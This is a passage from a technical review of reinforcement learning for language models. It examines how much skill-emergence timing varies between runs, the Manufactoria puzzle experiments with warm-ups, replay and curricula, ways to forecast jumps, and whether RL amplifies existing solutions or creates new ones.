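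Search agents show larger differences between runs during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained models with three seeds for each of three reward rules. Under a rule that gave partial credit for overlapping words, one seed's test score collapsed between steps 130 and 190 and then recovered, while another seed reached the highest score in the study at step 310. Under a rule that rewarded only exact answers, one seed improved late, but it also trained for longer than the other two, which might have improved late as well if they had continued.

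When training stops too early, a run that would have learned later can look like one that is unable to learn. When Mao and colleagues stopped training four copies of one OLMo-2 checkpoint, three had learned the arithmetic task and the fourth had not. The fourth may have been unable to learn it, or it may have been about to improve suddenly. Copies of much earlier checkpoints all failed, and copies of much later ones nearly all succeeded, so chance mattered most when the model was only just ready to learn. In the mouse experiments, chance likewise mattered most at the boundary between two routes.

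Variation between seeds can also lead researchers to credit a training method with an effect it didn't have. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when to speak in a group conversation. Two versions of the reward produced scores of 0.520 and 0.549, compared with 0.536 before training. Repeating one version with other seeds produced differences just as large, so comparing a single run of each would have been misleading.

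These language-model studies used two to four runs per setting, far too few to measure how much the time to a jump varies. Evidence from supervised pretraining is mixed too. The copying ability in the Pythia models appeared at unpredictable times, whereas *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the onset of a related attention mechanism hardly varied across three seeds.

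### What would settle the question

The main weakness of nearly all this evidence is the small number of runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with three seeds and estimates that accuracy varied between them with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. With only three runs, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The table shows how more runs reduce the uncertainty in both the spread in timing and the share of runs that end up with a particular strategy. The middle column assumes that the times, or their logarithms, are normally distributed.

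| Runs | True spread, as a multiple of the measured spread | True share, if half the runs choose a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 7% to 93% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 19% to 81% |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 31% to 69% |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 | 40% to 60% |

About 30 runs would be enough to tell whether the spread in emergence times is as large as the average time or only a third of it. They would also have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a given strategy that emerges in 10% of runs. It takes about 100 runs to estimate to within 10 percentage points how often each of two strategies occurs.

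Besides the final score, researchers would also need to record when the agent in each run first succeeds with the new behaviour, and when the behaviour reaches 1%, 10% and 90% of attempts. If chance exploration causes the delay, most of the variation in timing between runs should come before the first success. If gradient dynamics cause it, runs should take about the same time to go from a given low frequency to the jump. In competitive games, researchers should also record how often opponents use the strategy that the new one counters, because if competition drives the change, the new strategy should follow the one it counters at a fairly regular interval.

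Some runs will end before the agent learns the strategy. Leaving them out would make the average learning time look too short, but it would also be wrong to count them as permanent failures. Plotting the share of runs in which the agent has learned the strategy by each point in training avoids both mistakes. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) used such graphs for a simple task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with 2,048 runs per setting.

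Two further experiments would show which sources of randomness determine when a run jumps. The first would train one run for every combination of, say, ten sets of initial parameters and ten streams of random choices, for 100 runs, and check which of the two better predicts the time of the jump. The second would copy a run at several points during its plateau and continue each copy with different random choices. If the copies all jump at about the same time, the earlier part of the run had already fixed the timing, whereas widely spread times would mean that it still depended on the later random choices.

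Repeating a training run many times is practical for small games. Even hide-and-seek took only 34 hours to reach ramp defence in its default setup, so 30 repeats on the same hardware would take about six weeks.

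## Whether the delay can be shortened or predicted

Many things change together during training, so watching a run seldom shows why a skill appeared when it did. It is better to test a cause by intervening. If rare success causes the delay, making success more frequent should make the skill appear earlier; otherwise the timing should stay the same. In hide-and-seek, agents needed half as many samples to reach ramp defence when episodes started from situations they could still learn from, although the game was the same. For language models, *RL Grokking Recipe* reports the most detailed experiments of this kind, using a collection of programming problems called DELTA.

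### Puzzles without a first success

The main experiments use Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape marked with a sequence of colours. A factory has two kinds of component. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end. The factory accepts robots that reach the exit and rejects all others, including those that circle forever.

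The researchers wanted puzzles that no model could have met in pretraining. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, so the team invented a text language for describing factories and generated new puzzles in 14 families. They also argue that having only two components demands unusual strategies. This is the weakest of their reasons, because a factory of pullers is close to a finite-state machine, a standard idea in computer science. In an example from the paper, the untrained model already planned to build one, so the general approach was familiar to it even though the language was new. The task was to accept tapes with blue, red, red, red in a row anywhere on them, but the model's factory stopped at the first wrong colour instead of continuing to search.

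That example belongs to a family called HAS, in which the tape must contain a given string of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, made 128 attempts at each of 100 HAS test puzzles and failed all 12,800, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 742 other HAS puzzles, using 48 puzzles per update and 16 attempts at each. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test case, training stagnated, as it must if every attempt in a group gets the same score.

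The checker runs each program on several tapes, so a program can earn partial credit. When the reward was the share of tapes handled correctly, the model improved for about 100 updates and then stopped, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct. A program can sort many tapes correctly by the wrong rule, so this reward doesn't necessarily lead to a correct program.

After this warm-up, the researchers switched back to pass/fail reward. For about 450 updates, under 1% of the model's programs passed. The pass rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved nearly all the test puzzles.

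Neither reward had worked alone. After the warm-up, the model evidently wrote an occasional fully correct program, which the pass/fail reward could then reinforce. This supports the exploration explanation for the original failure. The way performance was measured can't explain it, since the two-stage training changed what the model learned.

The 450 updates after the warm-up differ because successes were available by then. At a success rate of 0.01%, the 768 attempts in each update would produce about one success every 13 updates. At 1%, they would produce seven or eight per update. Gradient dynamics predict this kind of slow, self-reinforcing start.

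### What moved the jump

The team tried to shorten the plateau in two ways. In the first, experience replay, they stored correct programs and added up to three recent ones to the batch whenever the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to converge, probably because older versions of the policy had generated the stored programs.

Replay lets the model learn more than once from successes it has already found, though it does not directly produce new ones. In the two-action case, most of the plateau came from waiting for the policy to generate its own successes. Replay relieves that shortage, so its effect is evidence that having too few successes to learn from prolonged the plateau, even after the model had found its first ones.

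After a failed attempt, the second method used feedback from the checker to show the model which test cases had failed, then let it continue writing. Combined with replay, this also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable. The model often kept its original answer even after seeing the failures. Feedback gives each attempt a second chance to succeed, so this result fits the exploration explanation better.

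A warm-up also helped when success was rare but not absent. On the REGEX family, in which the tape must match a pattern with repeating parts, the untrained model already solved a few puzzles. After a warm-up of 100 updates with partial credit, the model improved quickly and steadily under pass/fail training. Without the warm-up, it improved slowly and sometimes got worse. If the length of a plateau is inversely proportional to the starting success rate, even a small increase in that rate should shorten it.

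The warm-up failed on the PREPEND family. In a typical puzzle, the factory must put blue and red at the beginning of the tape, but painters can only add colours to the end, so a solution has to move the whole tape round and recognise where it began. The partial score rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed every test. Partial credit shortens the delay only if improving the partial score also makes a complete solution more likely.

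The plateau and jump appeared in more than one model and puzzle. Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, showed the same pattern on HAS. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also showed it when learning to write programs that predict the position of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. The model could already solve some of the simplest tasks of this kind, so the team used pass/fail reward from the start, on 6,000 problems with moving walls, gravity or several balls. The success rate stayed near zero until about update 200, then jumped to about 0.7. On REGEX, continuing to train long after the jump made performance collapse.

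A serious weakness in the evidence on timing is that the published settings list only one seed. A run of 1,000 updates took about three days on 16 high-end GPUs. The contrast between stagnation and near-perfect performance is too large to dismiss, but if runs that differ only in seed can make the jump hundreds of updates apart, some of the apparent benefit of replay or feedback could be luck.

### Which easier problems help

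Training on easier puzzles can replace the warm-up. In DELTA, the model trained first on basic Manufactoria families, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. It mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, but its performance on HAS stayed low after COMPR, which required it to read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold.

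REGEX and HAS, unlike COMPR, both involve looking for patterns in a sequence. Difficulty alone did not determine whether the intermediate stage helped; the model needed to practise a skill that the final task would use. This supports the idea that what a policy learned in earlier training determines how long the delay lasts, even when that training was only the previous stage of reinforcement learning.

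*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) found the same selectivity in a simpler task. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was given a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and had to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. It never solved the hard version, which had ten branches with ten nodes each.

Three methods designed to cope with sparse reward failed as badly as ordinary training. The first estimated the value of each reasoning step by sampling several continuations from before and after it. If every continuation fails, every step has the same value and the model again learns nothing. The second used continuations from a stronger model. These solved the task and gave different steps different scores, but the trained model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters. The third encouraged varied answers and was also unstable.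 All the methods worked on a small graph that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

Adding easier graphs to the training data succeeded where these methods had failed, without any change to the learning algorithm:

- With five branches of five nodes in half the data, the model learned the hard graphs too.
- With two branches of five nodes, it learned to explore two branches and then answer, which is useless when there are ten.
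- With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack.

In the last two cases, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the problems. A mixture of all the graph types worked, so a researcher who doesn't know which easy problems are suitable can include several kinds. These results fit Huang and colleagues' theory that easier problems shorten a plateau by training a shared skill, but they also show that it can be hard to tell in advance which skills the problems share.

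### Counting the successes a run can expect

If a run needs a certain number of successes to escape its plateau, it should be possible to estimate its chances beforehand. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did this for their text puzzles, in which a small model must learn to switch tools after repeated failures. Before training, they calculated the expected number of successful groups:

$$\sum_{g}\Big[1-(1-q_g)^N\Big]$$

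Here $N$ is the number of attempts in a group, and $q_g$ is the chance that a single attempt at the problem in group $g$ switches tools and wins. The sum over all groups in the planned training run gives the expected number of successful groups. In 400 runs, this number was a good predictor of which runs would learn to switch. With about 10 expected successful groups, one run in ten learned; with 35, half did; and with 80, nine in ten did.

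The researchers then changed the training to see whether the count still held. In one comparison, every run made 102,400 attempts. With groups of 4, nine of ten runs learned to switch, but with groups of 256 only one did. A run with groups of 256 covered only 400 problems, and the lock had changed in about 5% of them, so the model could learn that switching helps from at most about 20 groups, however many attempts each contained.

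More training also helped when the switch was so rare that no run had learned it on the original budget. The researchers gave 20 runs four or eight times as much training. The count predicted that 15.1 of them would learn, and 15 did. Restarting, by contrast, can throw away progress that a run is making on a plateau. When the researchers split one budget into eight fresh starts, only three of ten seeds learned in any of them, compared with nine of ten in a single long run.

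These results support both the exploration and the gradient-dynamics explanations, because the model has to find the new action and find it often enough for the updates to accumulate. The figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this training recipe, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number needed. The count predicts whether a run will learn within a given budget, but only roughly when.

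This approach would have been little use for Manufactoria. The 12,800 failures would be about as likely with a success rate of one in a million as with one in a trillion. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could work with very small probabilities because their model chose from a short list of actions and they knew which one was right. For a Manufactoria puzzle, nobody can list all the correct programs and add up their probabilities.

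### Predictions from the starting model

For larger models, researchers usually have to rely on sampling. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, so measuring pass@k first may help researchers judge whether training is worthwhile, using little compute.

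A model's single-attempt accuracy before reinforcement learning can be a misleading predictor of its accuracy afterward. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), training a model to imitate the same worked solutions for more rounds can raise its score but reduce its gains from reinforcement learning, sometimes leaving it with a lower final score. The paper's alternative predictors improved the correlation with final results by up to 0.5.

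*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring whether a model ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each component skill separately. In synthetic tasks with three small models, some checkpoints performed every skill reliably but still failed to improve, because no complete solution turned up during training. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the skills, the models occasionally produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then achieved large gains. Like the DELTA warm-up, this practice supplied the first successes that training had otherwise failed to produce.

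Predicting which individual problems a model will learn is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 training runs from two starting models with 1.5 billion parameters each. It focused on competition problems that the starting model solved at least once, but in no more than about 10% of its sampled attempts.

Runs by different groups, with different data and algorithms, tended to improve on the same problems. From this agreement, Duan estimated that a perfect predictor of the average gain would reach a correlation of about 0.9. But gains correlated only weakly (0.25) between the two starting models, which is good evidence that the runs inherited their shared pattern mostly from the starting model rather than from the problems.

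The usual measurements are poor predictors of later gains. The starting success rate had a correlation with those gains of only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. The next table shows how well several predictors did on a new run.

| Predictor of gains in a new run | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Best single measurement of the starting model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
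| Success rate of a larger model | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| All advance measurements combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Gains in one earlier run by another group | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The gain in an earlier run from the same starting model was the best predictor of a run's gain, though part of its advantage was an artefact. Both gains were measured against the same estimate of the starting success rate, so an error in that estimate made them look more alike. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than those for the other predictors.

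What makes a problem learnable is therefore partly present before training, but researchers can detect it better by training the model than by testing it. Duan's sample also leaves out problems with no observed success, where a prediction would be most useful. In addition, Duan measured the size of the gain, not when it occurred.

### Curves fitted to training compute

A different approach is to extrapolate from the early part of a run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted average performance to an S-shaped curve:

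$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the average success rate after an amount of compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets the curve's steepness.

| Compute, as a multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Share of gain, $B=1$ | $B=2$ | $B=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
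| 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.33 | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

The researchers measured performance every 100 updates on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) and continued training to 100,000. For a much larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and continued to 45,000. Both runs closely followed the extrapolated curves. In three repeats of their preferred recipe, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

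The fits are impressively accurate, but they leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because including them made the estimates less stable. They also work only for training recipes that remain stable. Early performance does not reliably indicate the ceiling. For instance, allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a better final result.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on problems unlike the training data. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, either alone or with some programming, and fitted curves to the first 200 updates. They then continued training to update 350, nearly doubling the compute. Besides the S-shaped curve, they tried one in which performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles.

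The steadily rising curve and the S-shaped curve were often almost indistinguishable up to update 200, so the researchers could not have known from the early data which to trust. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the steady rise, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but less reliable for programming, planning and individual benchmarks.

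Cheng and colleagues also derive both curves from a model in which training shifts probability toward strategies that work. In the derivation, each curve approximates a limited stretch of that shift well. This gives no reason to expect that a curve fitted to a plateau will predict when the jump at its end will come.

### Dating a single skill

A smooth average can hide jumps that happen at different times, as the prompts in the Pythia tests showed. If the jumps on individual problems are spread over the run in the right way, the average follows the fitted curve exactly. The curve would then predict how many problems the model will have learned by a given time, but not which ones.

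A single new skill can also have too small an effect on the average to detect. If five of the 1,000 held-out problems depend on it, learning it completely raises the average by half a percentage point, well within the uncertainty in the ceiling. Fitting a curve to that skill alone would not help much either. With $B=2$, about the value that Khatri and colleagues found for their recipe, a model that has made 1% of its eventual gain after 450 updates should need about 4,500 to get halfway, but in the Manufactoria run success rose sharply soon after update 450. Curve fitting is more promising for the smooth growth of code use in some mathematics runs, because the behaviour was never absent for long in those runs.

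Forecasting when a capability will emerge may require looking inside the network. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random seeds to predict the next token. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, each learned to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. To do this, each first had to develop an attention head that looks at the previous token.

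That head appeared a median of 975 steps before the skill did, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs learned it. Adding 975 steps to the time the head appeared predicted when the skill would emerge to within about 150 steps in all 15 runs held back for testing. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, when the jump had practically begun.

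However, the warning sign can appear even when the skill never develops. Howe designed a second language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and trained ten networks that could not learn the copying skill. The head formed in all ten, so all ten warnings were false. There were no false warnings when Howe also required an early rise in copying performance.

The interval of 975 steps did not hold in general either, since halving the learning rate more than doubled it. A proportional rule worked better, because the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the jump, whatever the settings.

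These networks learned from feedback on every token, so Howe's results don't show that the same forecasts are possible when a model must wait for its own successes before it can learn. The forecasts also depend on knowing which internal change comes before the jump. For Manufactoria, researchers would have to identify such a change in models that had already made the jump, then test whether it predicts the jump in new runs, including runs on puzzles like PREPEND where the jump never happens.

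## Whether reinforcement learning reaches new solutions

Before training, the language model in the Manufactoria experiments failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 HAS puzzles. After training, it solved nearly all of the puzzles. Researchers disagree about what such a result means. Some think it shows amplification, meaning that the starting model could already reach a solution and reinforcement learning made it more probable. Others think training can produce solutions that the starting model could not reach in any realistic number of attempts. The best-known evidence for amplification is the pass@k comparisons by Yue and colleagues, but other researchers claim to have found exceptions in several experiments.

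### Reliability and reach

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the two possibilities formal definitions. They extend pass@k to agents that use tools. In PASS@(k,T), each of the $k$ attempts may include up to $T$ rounds of tool use. The capability boundary of a policy $\pi$ is the set of problems $q$ that it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts:

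$$\mathcal{B}_T(\pi) = \{\,q : \lim_{k\to\infty} \text{PASS@}(k,T)(q,\pi) > 0\,\}$$

Training expands capability if the trained policy can solve a problem that the starting policy cannot. It improves efficiency on a problem both policies can solve if it raises the chance of success in a single attempt.

Taken literally, this definition makes expansion impossible for most language models. A softmax gives every token some probability, so every finite text has some chance of appearing, including a correct solution to any problem. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore count only the solutions a model can produce within practical limits on sampling and search, which they call its accessible support. A solution belongs to this set only if the model produces it often enough to be found in a feasible number of attempts.

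Researchers often judge expansion by comparing the pass@k curves of the base and trained models. If the trained model's lead shrinks as $k$ grows, they infer a gain in reliability, and if it widens, they infer new solutions. But the lead can also widen when training only amplifies solutions the base model already produces. For example, if training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, the lead on that problem grows from about 1 percentage point at $k=1$ to about 62 points at $k=100$.

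| Attempts | Before training | After training | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 1 |
| 64 | 0.6% | 47% | 47 |
| 512 | 5% | 99% | 94 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% | 37 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 100% | 1 |

The trained model's lead over the starting model grows until about 460 attempts and disappears only after tens of thousands. A study that stopped at 512 attempts would measure a lead close to the maximum, even though the starting model could already solve the problem.

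### What repeated failure can rule out

If a model fails $n$ independent attempts at a problem, its true success rate may still be above zero. The highest rate $p$ that would give at least a 5% chance of $n$ failures in a row satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so for large $n$ it is about $3/n$. For 128 failures, it is 2.3%.

The Manufactoria run made 768 attempts per update, or about 346,000 in the 450 updates before success rose sharply. The last column shows how many successes that many attempts would produce at the highest success rate consistent with an evaluation's results.

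| Failed attempts at a problem | Highest rate still possible | Expected successes in 346,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 59,000 |
| 64 | 4.6% | 15,800 |
| 128 | 2.3% | 8,000 |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 1,000 |

Training can therefore find solutions that an evaluation misses. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, 128 attempts would almost certainly find nothing, but the run would produce three or four successes. (A warm-up had already changed the model before this run, so these were not attempts by the original model.)

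Pooling all 100 puzzles gives a tighter upper limit of about 1 in 4,000 on the average success rate, though the rate on a few puzzles could be much higher. The training run made only about 470 attempts at each of its 742 puzzles, but a success on one puzzle could help the model with the others.

### Composing separately learned functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They invented 25 string functions, such as removing the vowels or rotating the letters, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned each function by imitating correct worked answers. It then practised compositions, in which one function's output is the next one's input, through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final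 string. They tested the model with functions it had learned individually but never combined during reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90% but left it near zero on compositions of three or more. Training on compositions of two instead raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on compositions of three, and from 1% to 15% on compositions of four. Repeatedly training the model to imitate its own correct answers to the same two-function problems reached only 15% on compositions of two, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning, and never more than 2.6% on compositions of three.

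The model's mistakes changed too. Before this practice, it ignored part of the composition in over half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it no longer did this, and its most common mistake was applying a single function incorrectly. The skill also carried over to the number game Countdown, but only in a model that had already learned the basic Countdown skills. That model's accuracy on problems with three numbers rose from 17% to 35% without any reinforcement learning on Countdown.

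These results show that the model learned a general way of composing functions. They are weaker evidence that the starting model could not do this, because it solved 5% of three-function problems and so could already compose functions sometimes. The better evidence comes from compositions of five functions, where the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Even on the five-function problems it never solved, the starting model could still have a success rate of up to 0.3% per attempt.

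*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) raises a different objection. Llama's pretraining text probably contained many composed functions, so reinforcement learning may have amplified a habit of composing them that the model already had.

Other composition experiments suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model has already learned. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned two kinds of calculation in a finite number system, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for solving chains of three to five calculations. This training helped substantially if the models had earlier seen worked examples of two-part chains, but not at all if they had seen only the separate calculations. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

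The training problems also matter. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combining them, although practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, but a model that starts at 40% can already reach many of the solutions.

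Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree showing which numbers the model combined first. After reinforcement learning, the model could build trees with shapes that were absent from training. It mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. The order in which new combinations appear therefore depends partly on their structure.

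### Component skills and new combinations

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills in new ways only if it has already mastered each skill. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and invented biographies so that pretraining could not have supplied the answers. Some questions required the model to recall facts from training, others required it to find facts in the prompt, and the combined questions required both. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new editor, and the model would have to remember who her business partner was.

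| Supervised training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| The two separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |

The table gives accuracy on combined questions before reinforcement learning. Direct practice on these questions worked well when the test resembled the training data and poorly when it included an unfamiliar relation. After reinforcement learning with 12,800 combined questions, the model that had learned the separate skills nearly doubled its accuracy in all three tests. Models that had seen a small share of the combined questions started with similar accuracy but gained almost nothing, so initial accuracy does not explain the difference.

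In the pass@k curves, reinforcement learning gave the model trained on the separate skills a lead that persisted at 512 attempts. The lead had closed by 32 attempts when the model was trained on combined questions instead. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created new abilities in the first case and amplified existing ones in the second.

An amplification theorist can reply that the model with the separate skills already answered about a quarter to a third of the combined questions, so it could evidently combine the two sources already. The lead at 512 attempts is also compatible with that model having success rates of up to 0.6% on the questions it never answered. The experiment does establish that two models with similar scores can respond very differently to the same training.

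### Longer training

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning appears only to amplify existing solutions because most training runs are too short. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), which argues that prolonged training can solve problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. They also cite the standard reply that a policy learning from its own attempts cannot amplify a solution it has zero probability of producing.

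Both sides should expect longer training to help. More attempts make a rare solution more likely to turn up, and if a solution is practically absent, more updates give the policy time to learn easier solutions that bring it closer. So a long run solving more problems than a short one doesn't distinguish between the two views, unless the researchers also give the starting model as many attempts as the long run made.

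The zero-probability argument is correct but rarely applies strictly, because a softmax rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero. It also concerns particular solutions, whereas an update on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others, so a model can end up solving a problem on which it never received a reward.

### Agents that search for information

*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports this kind of generalisation in GLM 4.5 Air, a model the researchers trained to answer questions by searching large document collections. Before one training run, they had the model attempt each question 16 times and removed the questions it always or never answered correctly. Although the model did not train on the questions it had always failed, it later answered 37.2% of them correctly at least once in 16 attempts. No question went from always being answered correctly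 to never being answered correctly.

In another run, the model was trained to write reports on biomedical questions. After three rounds of training, the better of two reports from the trained model scored higher on average than the best of 16 from the original model. The researchers conclude that training did more than make existing answers more reliable.

But the original model can fail 16 times on a question it sometimes answers correctly. If it answers a question correctly 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts and a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16. Some of the 37.2% would therefore have changed category without any training. A second set of 16 attempts by the original model would show how many. The report-writing result is also hard to interpret as a count of newly solved problems, because the score depended on how many of the expected facts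 a report contained.

Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions, with a tool that returned one paragraph per search. They then tested it on three sets of 100 problems, with 64 attempts per problem. The first set had comparison questions, which needed two facts that the model could look up in either order. The second had bridge questions, which needed a chain of facts, such as a film's director and then the director's nationality. The third had mathematics problems, which the model attempted without a tool, as a control.

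| Problems | Solved before training | Solved after | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the trained model did slightly worse than the original with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), but it overtook the original at about four attempts and had its largest lead at 64. This is the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues found, and the researchers interpret it as a real expansion of what the agent can do.

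The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. Three mathematics problems also changed in each direction, although the training was unrelated to mathematics. The checkpoint from step 850 of 1,000 solved only 78 bridge questions, one more than the original model.

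Most bridge questions also did not depend on a chain of searches. The original model could solve 67 of them with a single search per attempt, so allowing more searches added only about ten. In all five newly solved cases, the original model had found the right intermediate fact in its first search but failed to use it properly.

Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting, in which training makes the more successful existing strategies more likely but adds few new ones. Their evidence is stronger for a difference between training with rewards and training by imitation. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions solved only 73 bridge questions. Only the model trained with rewards could solve nine of the bridge questions, and only the imitator could solve one other. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. The imitator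 also tried fewer different sequences of searches, an average of 15 per question compared with 45 for the model trained with rewards.

### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

The best evidence for new solutions comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, because they controlled the pretraining data and could check every step. They trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. For example, one rule contracts "ae" to "c", and another contracts "bc" to "a". The pretraining data contained only single applications of such rules. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens.

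On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model had to find valid shortcuts, such as contracting "bae" directly to "a". At the two highest difficulty levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 11,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included only the three lower levels.

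The shortcuts appeared late. At first, training made the model better at applying single rules. Shortcuts that combined successive steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps around iteration 12,500. Shortcuts that carried out independent steps simultaneously appeared even later. By the end, most of the shortcuts the model used were ones it had found earlier in training.

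Imitation of the model's own successes improved performance sooner but levelled off. It also produced plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid. The difference follows from how GRPO treats failures. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and that a certain rewrite appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain it gives a total proportional to

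$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Training thus favours rewrites that are more common among successes than failures. Imitation uses only the successes, so it copies any invalid steps they contain.

The shortcuts still depended on pretraining. The model never reliably developed them when the pretraining data contained few runs of successive contractions, and adding more non-consecutive contractions did not help. The model had to learn some step-by-step string reduction in pretraining before reinforcement learning could compress those steps.

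The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four levels where the step-by-step route was too long. It used 16 attempts per circuit, and the starting model rarely succeeded even with 1,024. It also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with "X" in seven of nine test circuits, though nobody had demonstrated this shortcut and training had not required it. (Y xor Y is always false.)

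Amplification could still explain the result in two ways. First, the pretrained model may have produced the right shortcuts by mistake at a very low rate, and thousands of training iterations gave many more chances to find them than the evaluation did. Second, the token limit created much of the difficulty. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of the same problems by the long route, in which case reinforcement learning found shorter solutions to problems the model could already solve. But the shortcuts were absent from the pretraining data and spread in stages as the policy changed, a process that a simple increase in the probability of complete solutions does not describe well.

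### When complete solutions are missing

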